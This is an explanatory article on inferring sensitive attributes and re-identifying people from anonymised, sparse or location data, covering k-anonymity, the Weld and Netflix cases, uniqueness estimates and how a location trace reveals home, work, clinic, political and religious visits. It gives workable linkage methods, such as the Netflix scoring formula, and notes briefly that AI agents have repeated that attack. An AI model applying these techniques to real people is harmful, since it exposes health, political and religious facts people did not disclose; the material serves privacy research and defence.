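# Inferring sensitive attributes from sparse, minimal and anonymised data

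## What are removing names and collecting less supposed to protect?

Sensitive attribute inference means working out a fact that a person has not disclosed, such as an illness, a political belief or a relationship, from data about something else. The data can be sparse, such as a few places visited, a list of purchases or a hospital record with the name removed. Hospitals, statistical offices, shops and app makers hold such records on nearly everyone, and many share or publish some of this data, often for research.

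Removing names is supposed to stop anyone from tracing a record to a person, and collecting less is supposed to leave less data for anyone to misuse. Both safeguards concern the data itself, but someone can use the remaining data to infer facts that the dataset doesn't contain.

Garfinkel, Near and colleagues write in a 2023 guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that people thought for decades that removing identifying information was enough, but research since the mid-1990s has shown otherwise. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who did some of the earliest of that research, wrote in *k-anonymity* (2002) that organisations usually remove names, addresses and telephone numbers and assume that the data are anonymous because they look anonymous.

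Data minimisation is the principle of collecting and keeping only the personal data that a stated purpose needs. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, suggests in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that firms copying web pages to train AI systems use filters to keep out whole categories of data.

Consent means that a person agrees to a use of their data after learning what that use will be. US law on official statistics, for instance, requires an agency to get a respondent's informed consent before disclosing their confidential answers in identifiable form for any purpose other than statistics.

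### The vocabulary

Removing names means removing direct identifiers, which identify a person on their own, such as a name, an email address or an identity number. It leaves quasi-identifiers, such as a birth date or a postcode, which help to narrow down who a person is. A combination of quasi-identifiers can single someone out even when each one is common. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, give the example of a street camera that shows many people in black suits and many people walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog.

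Auxiliary information is whatever an attacker knows about people from outside the dataset. "Attacker" is the field's word, and d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, apply it to anyone whose access may lead to re-identification, deliberately or by accident. Auxiliary information can be mundane. Garfinkel and colleagues imagine a hospital that deletes names and patient numbers from a list of test results but leaves in the room and time of each visit. Anyone with a second list of rooms, times and names can put the names back.

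If the hospital replaces direct identifiers with codes, the data is pseudonymised, and each person's records are still linked to one another. Researchers want these links so they can follow a patient over time, but the links also let an attacker combine clues about that patient. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from around 650,000 users under code numbers, and journalists identified one of the users from the content of her searches.

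Anonymised data have been treated so that, by the standard in force, nobody can identify the people in them. How strict that standard should be is a legal question, and experts disagree on whether to use the term "anonymised" at all. Garfinkel and colleagues avoid it because a publisher cannot know what auxiliary datasets exist. The EDPB uses it and asks that the likelihood of identification be insignificant, though not necessarily zero.

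In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues define a sensitive attribute as one whose value for any particular individual must stay secret from people who have no access to the original data. A hospital may reveal that it treats cancer patients, for example, but not who they are. A sensitive attribute can also act as a quasi-identifier, though. A colleague who already knows someone's diagnosis can use it to help find that person's record and read the rest of it.

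### Ten patients

Take an invented psychiatric clinic that publishes ten records, one for each of its patients.

| Record | Age band | Postcode area | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–29 | 41 | F | Depression |
| 2 | 20–29 | 41 | F | Anxiety disorder |
| 3 | 20–29 | 41 | F | Eating disorder |
| 4 | 30–39 | 41 | M | Alcohol dependence |
| 5 | 30–39 | 41 | M | Alcohol dependence |
| 6 | 30–39 | 41 | M | Alcohol dependence |
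| 7 | 40–49 | 42 | F | Depression |
| 8 | 40–49 | 42 | F | Depression |
| 9 | 40–49 | 42 | F | Bipolar disorder |
| 10 | 70–79 | 42 | M | Depression |

Mr Hale's neighbour knows that he is 74, lives in area 42 and goes to the clinic. Only record 10 matches these details, so the neighbour can tell that it is his and read the diagnosis. Correctly linking a record without a name to a particular person is called re-identification.

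The neighbour's identification of record 10 depends heavily on knowing that Mr Hale is a patient. Suppose 400 men in their seventies live in area 42. Someone who has only a list of residents has a one in 400 chance of naming the right man. Garfinkel and colleagues therefore distinguish the probability for an attacker who knows that the target is in the data from the probability for one who does not. This knowledge is often easy to get. Machanavajjhala and colleagues point out that when the body that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees released their medical records, anybody who knew that a neighbour worked for the state could be almost certain that the neighbour was in the data.

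Mr Brandt is 35, lives in area 41 and is also known to be a patient. Records 4, 5 and 6 all fit him, and nobody can tell from the table which one is his. But all three have the same diagnosis, so anyone who knows these facts about him can learn from the table that he is dependent on alcohol. This is attribute inference, which means working out an undisclosed fact about a person, with or without finding their record.

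Membership inference is working out whether a person's data were in the dataset. Suppose area 41 is a small island where exactly four men in their thirties live. An employer there who doesn't know which islanders see a psychiatrist can count three such men in the table and infer that each of the four has a three-in-four chance of being a patient. The fourth man, who knows he has never been to the clinic, can be certain that the other three are patients. Being in a psychiatric clinic's dataset is itself sensitive information. The EDPB gives a milder example, in which somebody infers from a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club that Alex belongs to the club.

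The employer has learned something without being sure of it, as is usual. Garfinkel and colleagues describe an intruder who goes from 50% to 90% confident that a certain person is in a dataset. They count that as a disclosure, even though the person may not be in it.

In *SoK*, Powar and Beresford reviewed 94 attacks from the literature and found a common mechanism behind all of these aims. They call it linkage, which means the attacker combines the dataset with information from elsewhere. They argue that a publisher can rarely guarantee that no damaging combination exists, and has to manage the risk instead.

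### k-anonymity and the shared diagnosis

The best-known early way to protect people like Mr Hale is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. This is a property of the published table, whereas differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a release reveals. The clinic's table fails for any k above 1, because no other record shares record 10's quasi-identifiers. The clinic could delete record 10, or it could merge it with records 7 to 9 by giving all four the age band 40–79 and withholding their sex. Merging would leave groups of three, three and four records, making the table 3-anonymous.

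How much has the clinic gained? The formulas in privattacks' *Attack definitions*, part of the documentation of a software package, give an answer for an attacker who knows the age band, area and sex of a randomly chosen patient. With no such knowledge, the attacker picks the right row one time in ten. With it, the attacker picks blindly within the matching group, and succeeds on average in

(3 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/3 + 1) / 10 = 40%

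of cases in the original table. Blurring lowers this to 30%. To guess the diagnosis, the attacker names the commonest one in the group. That is right for one of the three women in their twenties, all three men in their thirties, two of the three women in their forties and the man in his seventies: seven patients in ten. After the blurring it is right for one, three and three. Still seven in ten.

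The protection worked against the loss it was built to prevent, but in this table it did nothing about the other one. Averages also hide differences in risk between people. Nothing changed for Mr Brandt, while the chance that an attacker picks Mr Hale's record fell from certainty to one in four, though "depression" is still the right guess for three of the four people in his new group.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues call Mr Brandt's problem the homogeneity attack. In their example, Alice sees an ambulance take away her neighbour Bob, looks him up in the hospital's 4-anonymous table by age and postcode, and finds four matching patients who all have cancer. They also estimated how common this might be in a table of 60,000 records in groups of five, with three equally likely diagnoses unrelated to age or address. The chance that all five members of a group share a diagnosis is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or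 1 in 81, so about 148 of the 12,000 groups would be uniform, exposing some 740 people. Real diagnoses are related to age and address, so the true number could be quite different. The small table Sweeney used to illustrate 2-anonymity also has two uniform pairs: two women with hypertension and two men with chest pain.

Varied diagnoses give only limited protection, because attackers can rule some out. A flatmate of one of the clinic's patients, a woman in her twenties, may see her eat normally, rule out the eating disorder and be left with two possible diagnoses. Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, ℓ-diversity, which requires each group to contain a good spread of sensitive values.

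### Counting the right guesses

An attacker who guesses about many people will get some right by luck, so the number of correct guesses alone means little. Suppose an analyst wants to find which of the clinic's ten patients have depression, and four do. The base rate, which is the frequency of the attribute in the group before anyone uses a clue, is 40%.

The analyst claims that the three women in their forties have depression. Two of them do, so the precision (the share of claims that are correct) is 67%. Four of the ten patients have depression, so the recall (the share of those patients the analyst identifies) is 50%. Claiming that all ten have depression would take no skill, and would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 40%, the base rate. Claiming it only of the man in his seventies would give 100% precision and 25% recall. Any report of a successful attack should therefore give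 the precision, the recall and the base rate.

People most often go wrong with rare attributes. Suppose one patient in a group of ten has bipolar disorder. An attacker who says that nobody has it is right about nine of the ten but has learned nothing. An attacker who says that all three women in their forties have it identifies the patient and is right more than three times as often as chance would predict, but also gives two other women a false psychiatric diagnosis. d'Entremont and colleagues note that incorrect claims like these can cause harm, as correct ones can.

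These sums are easy here because the diagnosis column is visible. An outsider who matches names to records usually has no way to check the matches, and may not know which are right. d'Entremont and colleagues had Google staff check the matches they suspected in a set of Google searches, because unverified matches can mislead. In a related example from the EDPB, somebody infers salaries from a staff dataset and gets one employee's right, but cannot tell whose. The EDPB does not regard that technique as effective.

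### Who might look

A stalker, a former partner or a hostile neighbour targets one person and knows that person well, including their age, address, habits and quite possibly their clinic. The EDPB observes that people this close to the target often have little access to the data. Once a table is published on the web, though, they can access it.

By contrast, a data broker (a company that gathers and sells personal information) knows a little about many people, perhaps their names, addresses, birth dates and purchases, and may not care which of them it matches to a record. Powar and Beresford separate targeted attacks from opportunistic ones for this reason. An opportunistic attacker can skim a table for records that stand out, like Mr Hale's, and then try to identify the people they describe.

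An employer can be expected to hold the exact birth dates, home addresses and sick leave dates of all its employees. A state has legal powers to gather more, as well as money, computers and specialists. A foreign intelligence service may ignore the laws that restrain a domestic one. The curious analyst is the least malicious of these. This person has lawful access to the data and perhaps no plan to identify anyone, but may recognise a cousin's record while working with it.

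Machanavajjhala and colleagues also assume that any attacker knows how the publisher blurred the table and may know general facts, such as how common cancer is among people over forty.

Where the data go determines which of these people a data holder must worry about. The EDPB describes a research institute that keeps a patient table under tight security. Friends and relatives could recognise a patient if they knew the patient was in the table, but the institute judges it extremely unlikely that a leak would reach them, so it leaves them out of its assessment. For public releases, however, Garfinkel and colleagues advise US agencies to assume that a dataset could face sustained attempts from anywhere in the world to identify people in it.

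The EDPB also warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, because that lack is hard to demonstrate and can change. Relying on an attacker's lack of skill is not much safer, because a business that cannot match the records itself can hire a firm that can.

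## How few facts single out one person, and how is the match made?

The neighbour who found Mr Hale's record had only ten candidates to choose from. Finding one person in a whole country takes more facts, but not many more. The number needed depends on how much information each fact gives, measured in bits. One bit halves the number of candidates. A fact that is true of a share p of the candidates gives log₂(1/p) bits, so a person's sex gives about 1 bit and a birthday without the year gives log₂(365), or about 8.5 bits.

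Singling out one person among 8 billion takes log₂(8,000,000,000), or about 33 bits of information. For the 340 million residents of the United States, it takes about 28. Three independent facts, each true of one person in a thousand, together carry almost 30 bits.

Bits from separate facts add up only if the facts are independent. Someone who knows that a person lives in a student hall learns little more from hearing that this person is 20. How much a fact narrows the search also depends on the person. A birth year of 1925 leaves far fewer candidates than a birth year of 1995, so the same kinds of facts can single out a very old person but not a student.

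### Birth date, sex and ZIP code

The classic test of this arithmetic uses birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code, the US postcode. There are about 33,000 ZIP codes, with an average of about 10,300 residents each. Eighty years of birthdays and two sexes make 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations, which leaves about 0.18 residents per combination. If residents fall into the combinations at random, the chance that nobody else in the ZIP code shares a given person's combination is

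(1 − 1/58,400)^10,299 ≈ e^(−0.18) ≈ 84%.

A count in bits supports this. *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts the three facts together at 29.7 bits, slightly more than the 28 needed to single out one person.

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that five-digit ZIP code, gender and date of birth were likely to make 87% of Americans unique (216 million of 248 million). Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, estimated only 61% from the same census and 63% from the 2000 census. Golle could not explain the difference because he lacked details about how Sweeney had collected and analysed the data.

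Sweeney's counting rule probably explains much of it. She divided the residents of each ZIP code into age bands and compared the number of people in each band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. If there were no more people than combinations, she counted everyone in the band as likely to be unique. Otherwise she counted no one. The band from 19 to 24 has 4,380 combinations, so a ZIP code with 4,000 residents of that age would add 4,000 unique people to her total, although only about 40% would really be unique because many would share a combination by chance. The rule can also undercount. A New York ZIP code that consists mostly of a university campus had 4,666 residents aged 19 to 24, so she counted none of them as unique, though about a third would be if they were spread randomly across the combinations. But most Americans lived where there were no more people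 than combinations, so overcounting had the larger effect.

Golle used the number n of people of the same sex and birth year in each ZIP code. If births are spread evenly over the year, the expected share of such a group with a unique birthday is (364/365)^(n−1). The typical American under 50 belonged to a group of about 200, for which the expected share is 58%.

Golle's figure is so far below 84% mainly because ZIP codes vary greatly in size and most people live in the big ones. Take two ZIP codes with 600 and 20,000 residents, which average 10,300. About 99% of residents are unique in the small one and 71% in the large one, but the large one has 33 times as many people, so the share for the two together is 72%. The simple formula would give Golle's 63% only if everyone lived in a ZIP code of about 27,000 people. Clusters of people of the same age also lower the share. The ZIP code of Camp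 Pendleton, a military base in California, had about 4,100 men aged 21, or about eleven for every birthday.

Golle's other results show that publishing less precise data can make far fewer people unique. Giving the month and year of birth instead of the full date reduces the unique share of the population from 63% to 4%, and giving only the year reduces it to 0.2%. The day of the month carries only about five bits of information, but few people remain unique without it. Replacing the ZIP code with the county, while keeping the full birth date, leaves 15% unique, but 44% of the population would be in a group of five or fewer, so this offers less protection than the 15% suggests.

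### Governor Weld's records

Sweeney's most famous match used the same three facts. When the Group Insurance Commission (GIC) released the medical records of Massachusetts state employees in the 1990s, it removed the names but left in ZIP codes, birth dates and sexes. William Weld, the state's governor, assured the public that the GIC had protected patients' privacy, according to *Lowering the cost of anonymization*.

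Sweeney, then a doctoral student, paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, the city where Weld lived. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Sweeney writes that six of them had Weld's birth date, three of the six were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. The birth date provided 13.2 bits of information, sex 1 bit and the ZIP code 1.6 bits. The total, about 15.7 bits, is the amount needed to single out one voter among 54,805. The same three facts then led to Weld's record in the insurance data, which included his diagnoses and prescriptions. The science writer Hayes (2014) reports that Weld confirmed the records were his.

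The epidemiologist Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, objected that a voter list omits some residents. Another man with Weld's birth date might have lived in the same ZIP code without registering to vote, and the record could have been that man's. To prove that a combination is unique, an attacker would need what Barth-Jones calls a perfect population register, which is rarely available.

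An attacker who knows that Weld is in the insurance data, as anyone would expect of a governor, can ignore any unregistered neighbour whom the GIC did not insure. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to estimate how many other people might match the record.

### Estimating uniqueness from a sample

Publishers often rely on that uncertainty by releasing only a sample. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) describes a hypothetical insurer that publishes 1,000 records from its 100,000 customers in California. An employer finds exactly one record with the birth date, sex, ZIP code and breast cancer diagnosis of an employee, John Doe. The insurer can reply that the record may belong to one of the 99,000 customers it left out or, if the employer doesn't know who insures Doe, to anyone else in California.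 Some statisticians and companies argue that this gives everyone in such a dataset plausible deniability.

Rocher and colleagues developed a method to calculate how plausible the denial is. It first estimates from the sample how common each value is in each column, such as how many people are men or have breast cancer, and then measures how strongly each pair of columns is related. A Gaussian copula combines these estimates. It treats each column as if its values came from an underlying bell curve, and uses correlations between the bell curves to reproduce the links between the columns. A fairly small sample is enough to estimate the 105 correlations between fifteen columns, whereas counting every possible combination of fifteen values would be infeasible.

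The fitted model yields the probability p that a random person has exactly Doe's combination of values. In a population of n people, the chance that he is the only one is then

(1 − p)^(n−1),

which is the ZIP code formula with an estimated probability in place of 1/58,400. The chance that a match to Doe is correct is higher, because an attacker who unknowingly chooses between two people will be right half the time. It is

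(1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np).

The model gives a 58% chance that Weld was the only person in Massachusetts with his birth date, sex and ZIP code, and a 77% chance that the match was correct. These estimates don't use his job or the chance that he was in the data, so they are better read as the odds for an ordinary resident with his details. Barth-Jones was right that the three facts alone did not make the match certain. If the records had also included the number of children, five in Weld's case, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

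Rocher and colleagues tested the method on 210 populations drawn from census records, surveys and a leaked Turkish population register. They had complete data for each population, so they could check the model's estimates. When the model was trained on only a 1% sample, on average about 7% of the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique were not. An attacker with such a tool can choose which matches to trust, even when most people in the population are not unique.

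The best-known figure from Rocher and colleagues is that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. This is an estimate of uniqueness calculated for Massachusetts, and nobody actually matched 99.98% of a dataset to names. To identify someone this way, an attacker would need the same 15 facts about a named person, without errors. Some companies hold that much data. Rocher and colleagues mention a dataset without names, sold by the data broker Experian, that had 248 attributes for each of 120 million US households.

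The method also assumes that the sample is random, or that its publisher has supplied weights to correct it. Hospital patients are not a random sample of the public, so for such data Rocher and colleagues suggest fitting the model to a census sample instead. Publishers can use the same idea to check a dataset before releasing it. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing*, a follow-up, used two kinds of copula to create an artificial population and counted how often an attacker starting from a published record would find the right person in it, which gave very accurate estimates of the risk.

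### How matching gets harder in a bigger crowd

A method that finds the right person among a hundred may fail among a million. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) presents a formula that uses small tests to predict how a method's correctness falls as the group grows. Correctness is the share of people in the group whom the method matches correctly. If a method is right for 99% of people in a group of 100 and for 80% in a group of 1,000, the formula forecasts about 21% in a group of 10,000.

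The formula has two adjustable numbers. One is the entropy, the average number of bits in the facts the attacker uses. The other describes the tail, or how far the bits are concentrated in rare combinations. The 33-bit rule can mislead because it ignores the tail and wrongly assumes that every combination is equally common. With facts worth 40 bits on average, seven more than the rule requires, an attacker could pick out 99% of the world's people if the tail is light but only 45% if it is heavy. When the tail is heavy, many people share common combinations and are hard to tell apart, while others have combinations so rare that they stand out even in a large population. As such a population grows, the share of people who are unique falls, but their number keeps rising.

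Rocher and colleagues checked the formula against 476 measured curves. Its forecasts of accuracy in groups ten times larger than those tested were typically off by about 5 percentage points for exact matching on facts such as birth dates, 4 for sets of items such as shopping baskets, and 10 for machine learning methods that match faces, movements or writing. They then extended four curves to very large populations. An older deep-learning method for identifying authors, tested on 500 people, lost accuracy quickly once there were more than 100 to 1,000 candidates. Google's FaceNet, a face recognition system tested on a million faces, would correctly match 62% of people from one photograph among the world's 7.5 billion people. Simple browser settings, such as installed fonts and screen size, would identify 75% of 4 billion devices.

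The last two figures are extrapolated far beyond the data. When Rocher and colleagues forecast results for groups 1,000 times larger than the test group, the typical error for machine learning methods was 23 percentage points, and the forecast for faces is for a group more than 7,000 times larger than the one tested. The difference between methods is more reliable than any single percentage.

### The apps on a phone

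How easily a list of apps can single out a person depends heavily on which facts the attacker has. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* (Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2021) studied a year of records from 3.5 million phone users in 33 countries. The records listed only the apps each person had used, without times or places, and left out apps the phone's maker had installed. Four apps were enough to single out 91.2% of the users.

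That figure is for a person's four rarest apps. An earlier version of the study, *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (Sekara, Mones and Jonsson, 2018), also tried four apps chosen at random from each person's list, and these singled out only 21.8% of people. Rarer apps single out more people because each carries more information. Four unrelated apps, each used by one person in ten, together carry 13 bits, which leaves about 350 candidates out of 3.5 million. Two unrelated apps, each used by one person in ten thousand, carry more than 26 bits, and 22 are enough to single out one person in 3.5 million.

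Adding users to the dataset protects people much more when the apps used to single them out are chosen at random than when they are their rarest. When the researchers increased the number of users from 1 million to 3.5 million, the share of people singled out by five random apps fell from 46% to 32%, while the share singled out by their five rarest apps fell only from 97% to 93%. They estimated that the five rarest apps would still single out 75–80% of people among 35 million, though they stress that this is uncertain.

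The rare-app figures fit a company that already has a full list of someone's apps and wants to find the same person in another dataset. The random-app figures are closer to what an acquaintance could do after glimpsing a few icons on a screen. In both cases, Sekara and colleagues use "re-identify" to mean finding a list that nobody else in the dataset has, and they did not attach a name to any of these lists. Movements single people out at least as readily. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) estimate in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* that four known points would be enough to single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million.

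### Matching film ratings

Birth dates either match or they don't, but what an acquaintance knows about someone's taste in films is vaguer and partly wrong, so matching it requires a method that tolerates errors. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, developed one and tested it on data from Netflix, then a DVD rental company.

In October 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, and offered a million dollars for a better way to recommend films. Each record listed the films one subscriber had rated, with the date and a score of one to five stars for each. Netflix said that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data, because it had released less than a tenth of its data and altered some of it. Narayanan and Shmatikov estimated that the release covered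 closer to an eighth of subscribers. They also found two acquaintances in the data and compared the published ratings with the originals. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one acquaintance, and 5 of 229 for the other.

The data were sparse, meaning that each subscriber had rated only a tiny fraction of the thousands of films. For most subscribers, nobody else in the dataset had a list of films that was more than half the same, even ignoring star ratings and dates. To apply k-anonymity, a publisher has to decide beforehand which columns are quasi-identifiers, and here any film could be one, depending on what the attacker knows.

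Narayanan and Shmatikov's algorithm first gives every record a score for how well it fits the attacker's knowledge. For each film that the attacker knows about, a record that contains the film earns

w × (e^(−|difference in stars| / 1.5) + e^(−|difference in days| / 30)), where w = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated the film).

The printed formula omits the minus signs and absolute values it needs for a closer fit to get a higher score. The weight w makes rare films count for more. An exact match on both rating and date adds two full weights. Errors reduce the score gradually, so a date 30 days off still gets 37% of the points for the date. A film missing from the record adds nothing, but it doesn't rule the record out.

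Suppose the attacker remembers three films a colleague has talked about, and two records match best. The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Film | Subscribers who rated it | Weight | Errors in record 1 | Record 1 earns | Errors in record 2 | Record 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 100,000 | 0.087 | 1 star, 3 days | 0.123 | none | 0.174 |
| Minor hit | 1,000 | 0.145 | 15 days | 0.233 | 60 days | 0.164 |
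| Obscure film | 100 | 0.217 | 6 days | 0.395 | film missing | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.751 | | 0.338 |

Record 2 fits the blockbuster perfectly, but record 1 wins easily because it contains the obscure film.

The attacker still has to decide whether to believe the result, because some record will score highest even when the target isn't in the dataset. The algorithm divides the gap between the best and second-best scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, which measures how much scores usually vary. Narayanan and Shmatikov call the result the eccentricity, and claim a match only if it is above 1.5. If the standard deviation in the example is 0.05, the eccentricity is (0.751 − 0.338) / 0.05, or about 8, and the attacker claims record 1. If the colleague had never rated the blockbuster, record 1 would lose those points, but the eccentricity would still be almost 6. If Netflix had not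 published the colleague's record, record 2 would score highest. If the next record then scored 0.30, the eccentricity would be about 0.8, and the attacker would not claim a match.

To measure how well the matching algorithm works, Narayanan and Shmatikov took subscribers' records, drew a few ratings from each, added errors to them, and gave them to the algorithm as the attacker's knowledge.

| What the attacker knows | Records singled out |
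|---|---|
| 2 films, with exact stars and dates within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 films, 2 of them possibly wrong, with dates within 14 days | 99% |
| 8 films outside the 500 most rated, 2 of them wrong, with no dates | 84% |

Finding one record among 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information. In the first row, two films did not single out 32% of subscribers, but for them the attacker was on average only about 3 bits short, leaving roughly eight candidates. When the researchers removed each target's record and ran the search again, the algorithm correctly returned no match in most cases.

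"Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets" also proves that a larger dataset gives little protection against this kind of attack. Suppose a wrong record has less than a one in ten chance of agreeing with each known fact. The chance that it agrees with eight facts is then below one in 100 million, and the chance that any wrong record among the 480,189 in the Netflix dataset does so is below half a per cent. If the dataset were ten times larger, the attacker would need only one more fact to keep the chance of a false match that low.

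In these tests, the attacker's knowledge came from the same records the attacker was trying to find. A real attacker would get it from another source, so Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried public ratings from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people often review films under their own names. The site's terms of use restricted automated copying, so they used only a few dozen people. They claimed two matches, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15, while nearly everyone else they tried scored 2 or less. One of the two Netflix records included films about politics and religion that its owner had not rated publicly, and the researchers guessed the person's political views from them.

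Narayanan and Shmatikov could not confirm either match, though the gaps are so wide that chance is an unlikely explanation. Two matches among a few dozen people show that the attack can work, but not how many IMDb users an attacker could find, as Narayanan and Shmatikov acknowledge. The guesses about views are weaker than the matches, because people also watch and rate films they disagree with. AI agents have since repeated the attack.

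### What a unique record proves

Most of the large percentages so far are shares of people who are unique in some dataset. To put a name to a unique record, an attacker also needs the record to be unique among everyone it could belong to, and a source that connects the same facts to a name. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Health Data in an Open World*, accept that uniqueness does not imply re-identification, but argue that it gives anyone who holds the right facts the opportunity to re-identify someone.

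Culnane and colleagues had worked on a dataset that Australia's health department published in 2016, with up to 30 years of medical bills for 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population. From news stories and Wikipedia pages, they collected well-known people's birth years and dates of childbirth, sports injuries or operations. They made 43 searches, and seven of them matched exactly one record. A 10% sample should have included only about four of the 43 people. Seven is not far from four, but the excess means that one or two matches could be coincidences, which is the sceptics' point. To check particular matches, the researchers used a second public dataset, which showed how often doctors had billed for each service in the whole country. Sometimes they could tell from it that nobody else in Australia could fit the record. A sample therefore does protect people against an attacker who has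 only the sample, but that protection can disappear when somebody publishes a related dataset.

Names can be easier to find than the objection suggests. Hayes describes a later study in which Sweeney and two colleagues tried to identify volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who post their genetic data online. Of the 579 profiles that gave a birth date, sex and ZIP code, the researchers matched 130 to unique entries in the voter lists, and the project confirmed at least 121 of those names. The incomplete register thus prevented most of the possible matches, but few of the matches they claimed were wrong. Hayes adds that certainty is the wrong standard. A court needs strong proof to convict someone, but even a tentative identification breaks a researcher's promise of confidentiality to patients.

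The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* accepts that Sweeney's work is important but argues that it does not condemn de-identification in general, because the publishers of the Weld and Netflix data had done little beyond removing names. Golle's figures support this for short records, since the three facts single out few people when the day of birth is left out. Long records are harder to protect. The Australian department had shifted every date by up to two weeks, yet more than 55,000 women in its dataset were still unique on their birth year and the dates when they had children. Culnane and colleagues calculated that shifts of up to 28 days would leave 30,000 of them unique, and shifts of up to 90 days more than 9,000. They call this only a small improvement, although with the largest shift about four-fifths of the women would no longer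 be unique. That shift would also make dates wrong by as much as three months, which would ruin many studies of pregnancy.

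## What can be learned from a few location points?

Mobile phones leave some of the longest records. A phone network logs which antenna each phone uses, and many apps log the phone's GPS position, so one person can leave hundreds of points in a week. Each point is a place and a time, and researchers call the series a trace.

Unicity measures how easily a few points pick out one trace. Take a random person u and draw p random points from that person's trace. Then count the traces in the dataset that contain all p points. The unicity ε_p is the probability that the count is one:

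ε_p = Pr(only u's trace contains the p points).

*Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) describes an attacker who knows that Scott went to a bakery on 23 September and to a restaurant on 24 September. If only one card record in the dataset shows purchases at both places on those days, the attacker can identify it as Scott's and read the rest of his purchases.

De Montjoye had used the measure two years earlier in a study of mobile phone users. The Journalist's Resource's summary, *Unique in the crowd*, describes 15 months of records from about 1.5 million people in a small European country, with places known to the nearest antenna and times to the hour. Four points singled out 95% of them. According to MIT Media Lab's *The Privacy Bounds of Human Mobility*, making the data less precise did little to protect people's privacy. Unicity fell roughly as the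 tenth root of the precision, so making places or times ten times coarser would remove only about a fifth of it (10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79).

The rule roughly fits a week of records from 2.2 million phones in Shanghai. In *De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2018) found that the share of phones that could be singled out from five points fell by 20% when time slots were widened from half an hour to four hours. Coarsening the data worked better in Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues' *There goes Wally* (2018), which used a single day of records from more than 30 million customers of a European network. Three or four points were still enough to single out a trace, but making timestamps 12 times coarser, or locations 25 times coarser, cut the chance of a unique match by up to a factor of four. That may be because each person's records for the day contained only about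 15 different places.

### Card payments and bigger crowds

The card study covered three months of purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. For each payment, the data gave the shop, the day and the price. Knowing the shop and day of four payments was enough to single out 90% of people. Adding a rough price, such as knowing that a $15.13 payment was between $5 and $16, raised unicity by 22% on average.

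De Montjoye and colleagues then blurred all three facts at once, by merging shops into groups of 350, replacing each date with a 15-day period and keeping the prices approximate. Four purchases now singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten still singled out more than 80%. Blurring like this therefore protects people from a colleague who remembers a few of their purchases, but does little against a company that has seen ten. Women were slightly easier to single out than men (93% against 89%), and people with high incomes were easier to single out than those with low ones (93% against 88%). These groups differed mainly in how they divided their time among shops.

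Experts disagree about how much a larger dataset would protect people. The de-identification specialist Khaled El Emam estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues object that his method always gives the lowest possible risk, because it assumes that everyone who isn't unique has exactly one double. They tested it on the records of a million phone users. Two points singled out 86% of people in a sample of 200,000. If everyone who wasn't unique in the full million had exactly one double, that double would have a one in five chance of also being in the sample. The 14% of the sample who weren't unique would then mean that 70% of the million had doubles and only 30% were unique. In fact, about 69% were unique. People who share two points with anyone tend to share them with many others, such as fellow commuters,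 so they are more likely to have a match in a small sample than El Emam's method assumes.

Four points singled out 98% of the full million. Farzanehfar and colleagues also proved that this share falls more slowly as a dataset grows, if people's traces are independent. Extending the last measured slope in a straight line therefore gives a minimum of 73% for 20 million people, still far above 1%. Their statistical model estimates about 99%, which must be slightly too high because the share can't rise as more people are added.

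### From points to habits

A location trace also shows how the phone's owner lives. Suppose an app records 84 points from one phone in a week, under a code number instead of a name. An attacker first looks for stops, using a clustering algorithm that groups points recorded, say, within 100 metres of each other over at least 15 minutes. The algorithm discards the 12 points recorded on the move and groups the other 72 into five stops.

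| Stop | Points | When | What the map shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Every night and all Saturday | Block of flats |
| B | 24 | Monday to Friday, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., but from 11 a.m. on Thursday | Secondary school |
| C | 2 | Thursday, 9.10 to 10.20 a.m. | Building with a kidney clinic and a dentist |
| D | 3 | Tuesday, 6 to 8 p.m. | Local office of a political party |
| E | 3 | Sunday, 10.30 a.m. to noon | Church |

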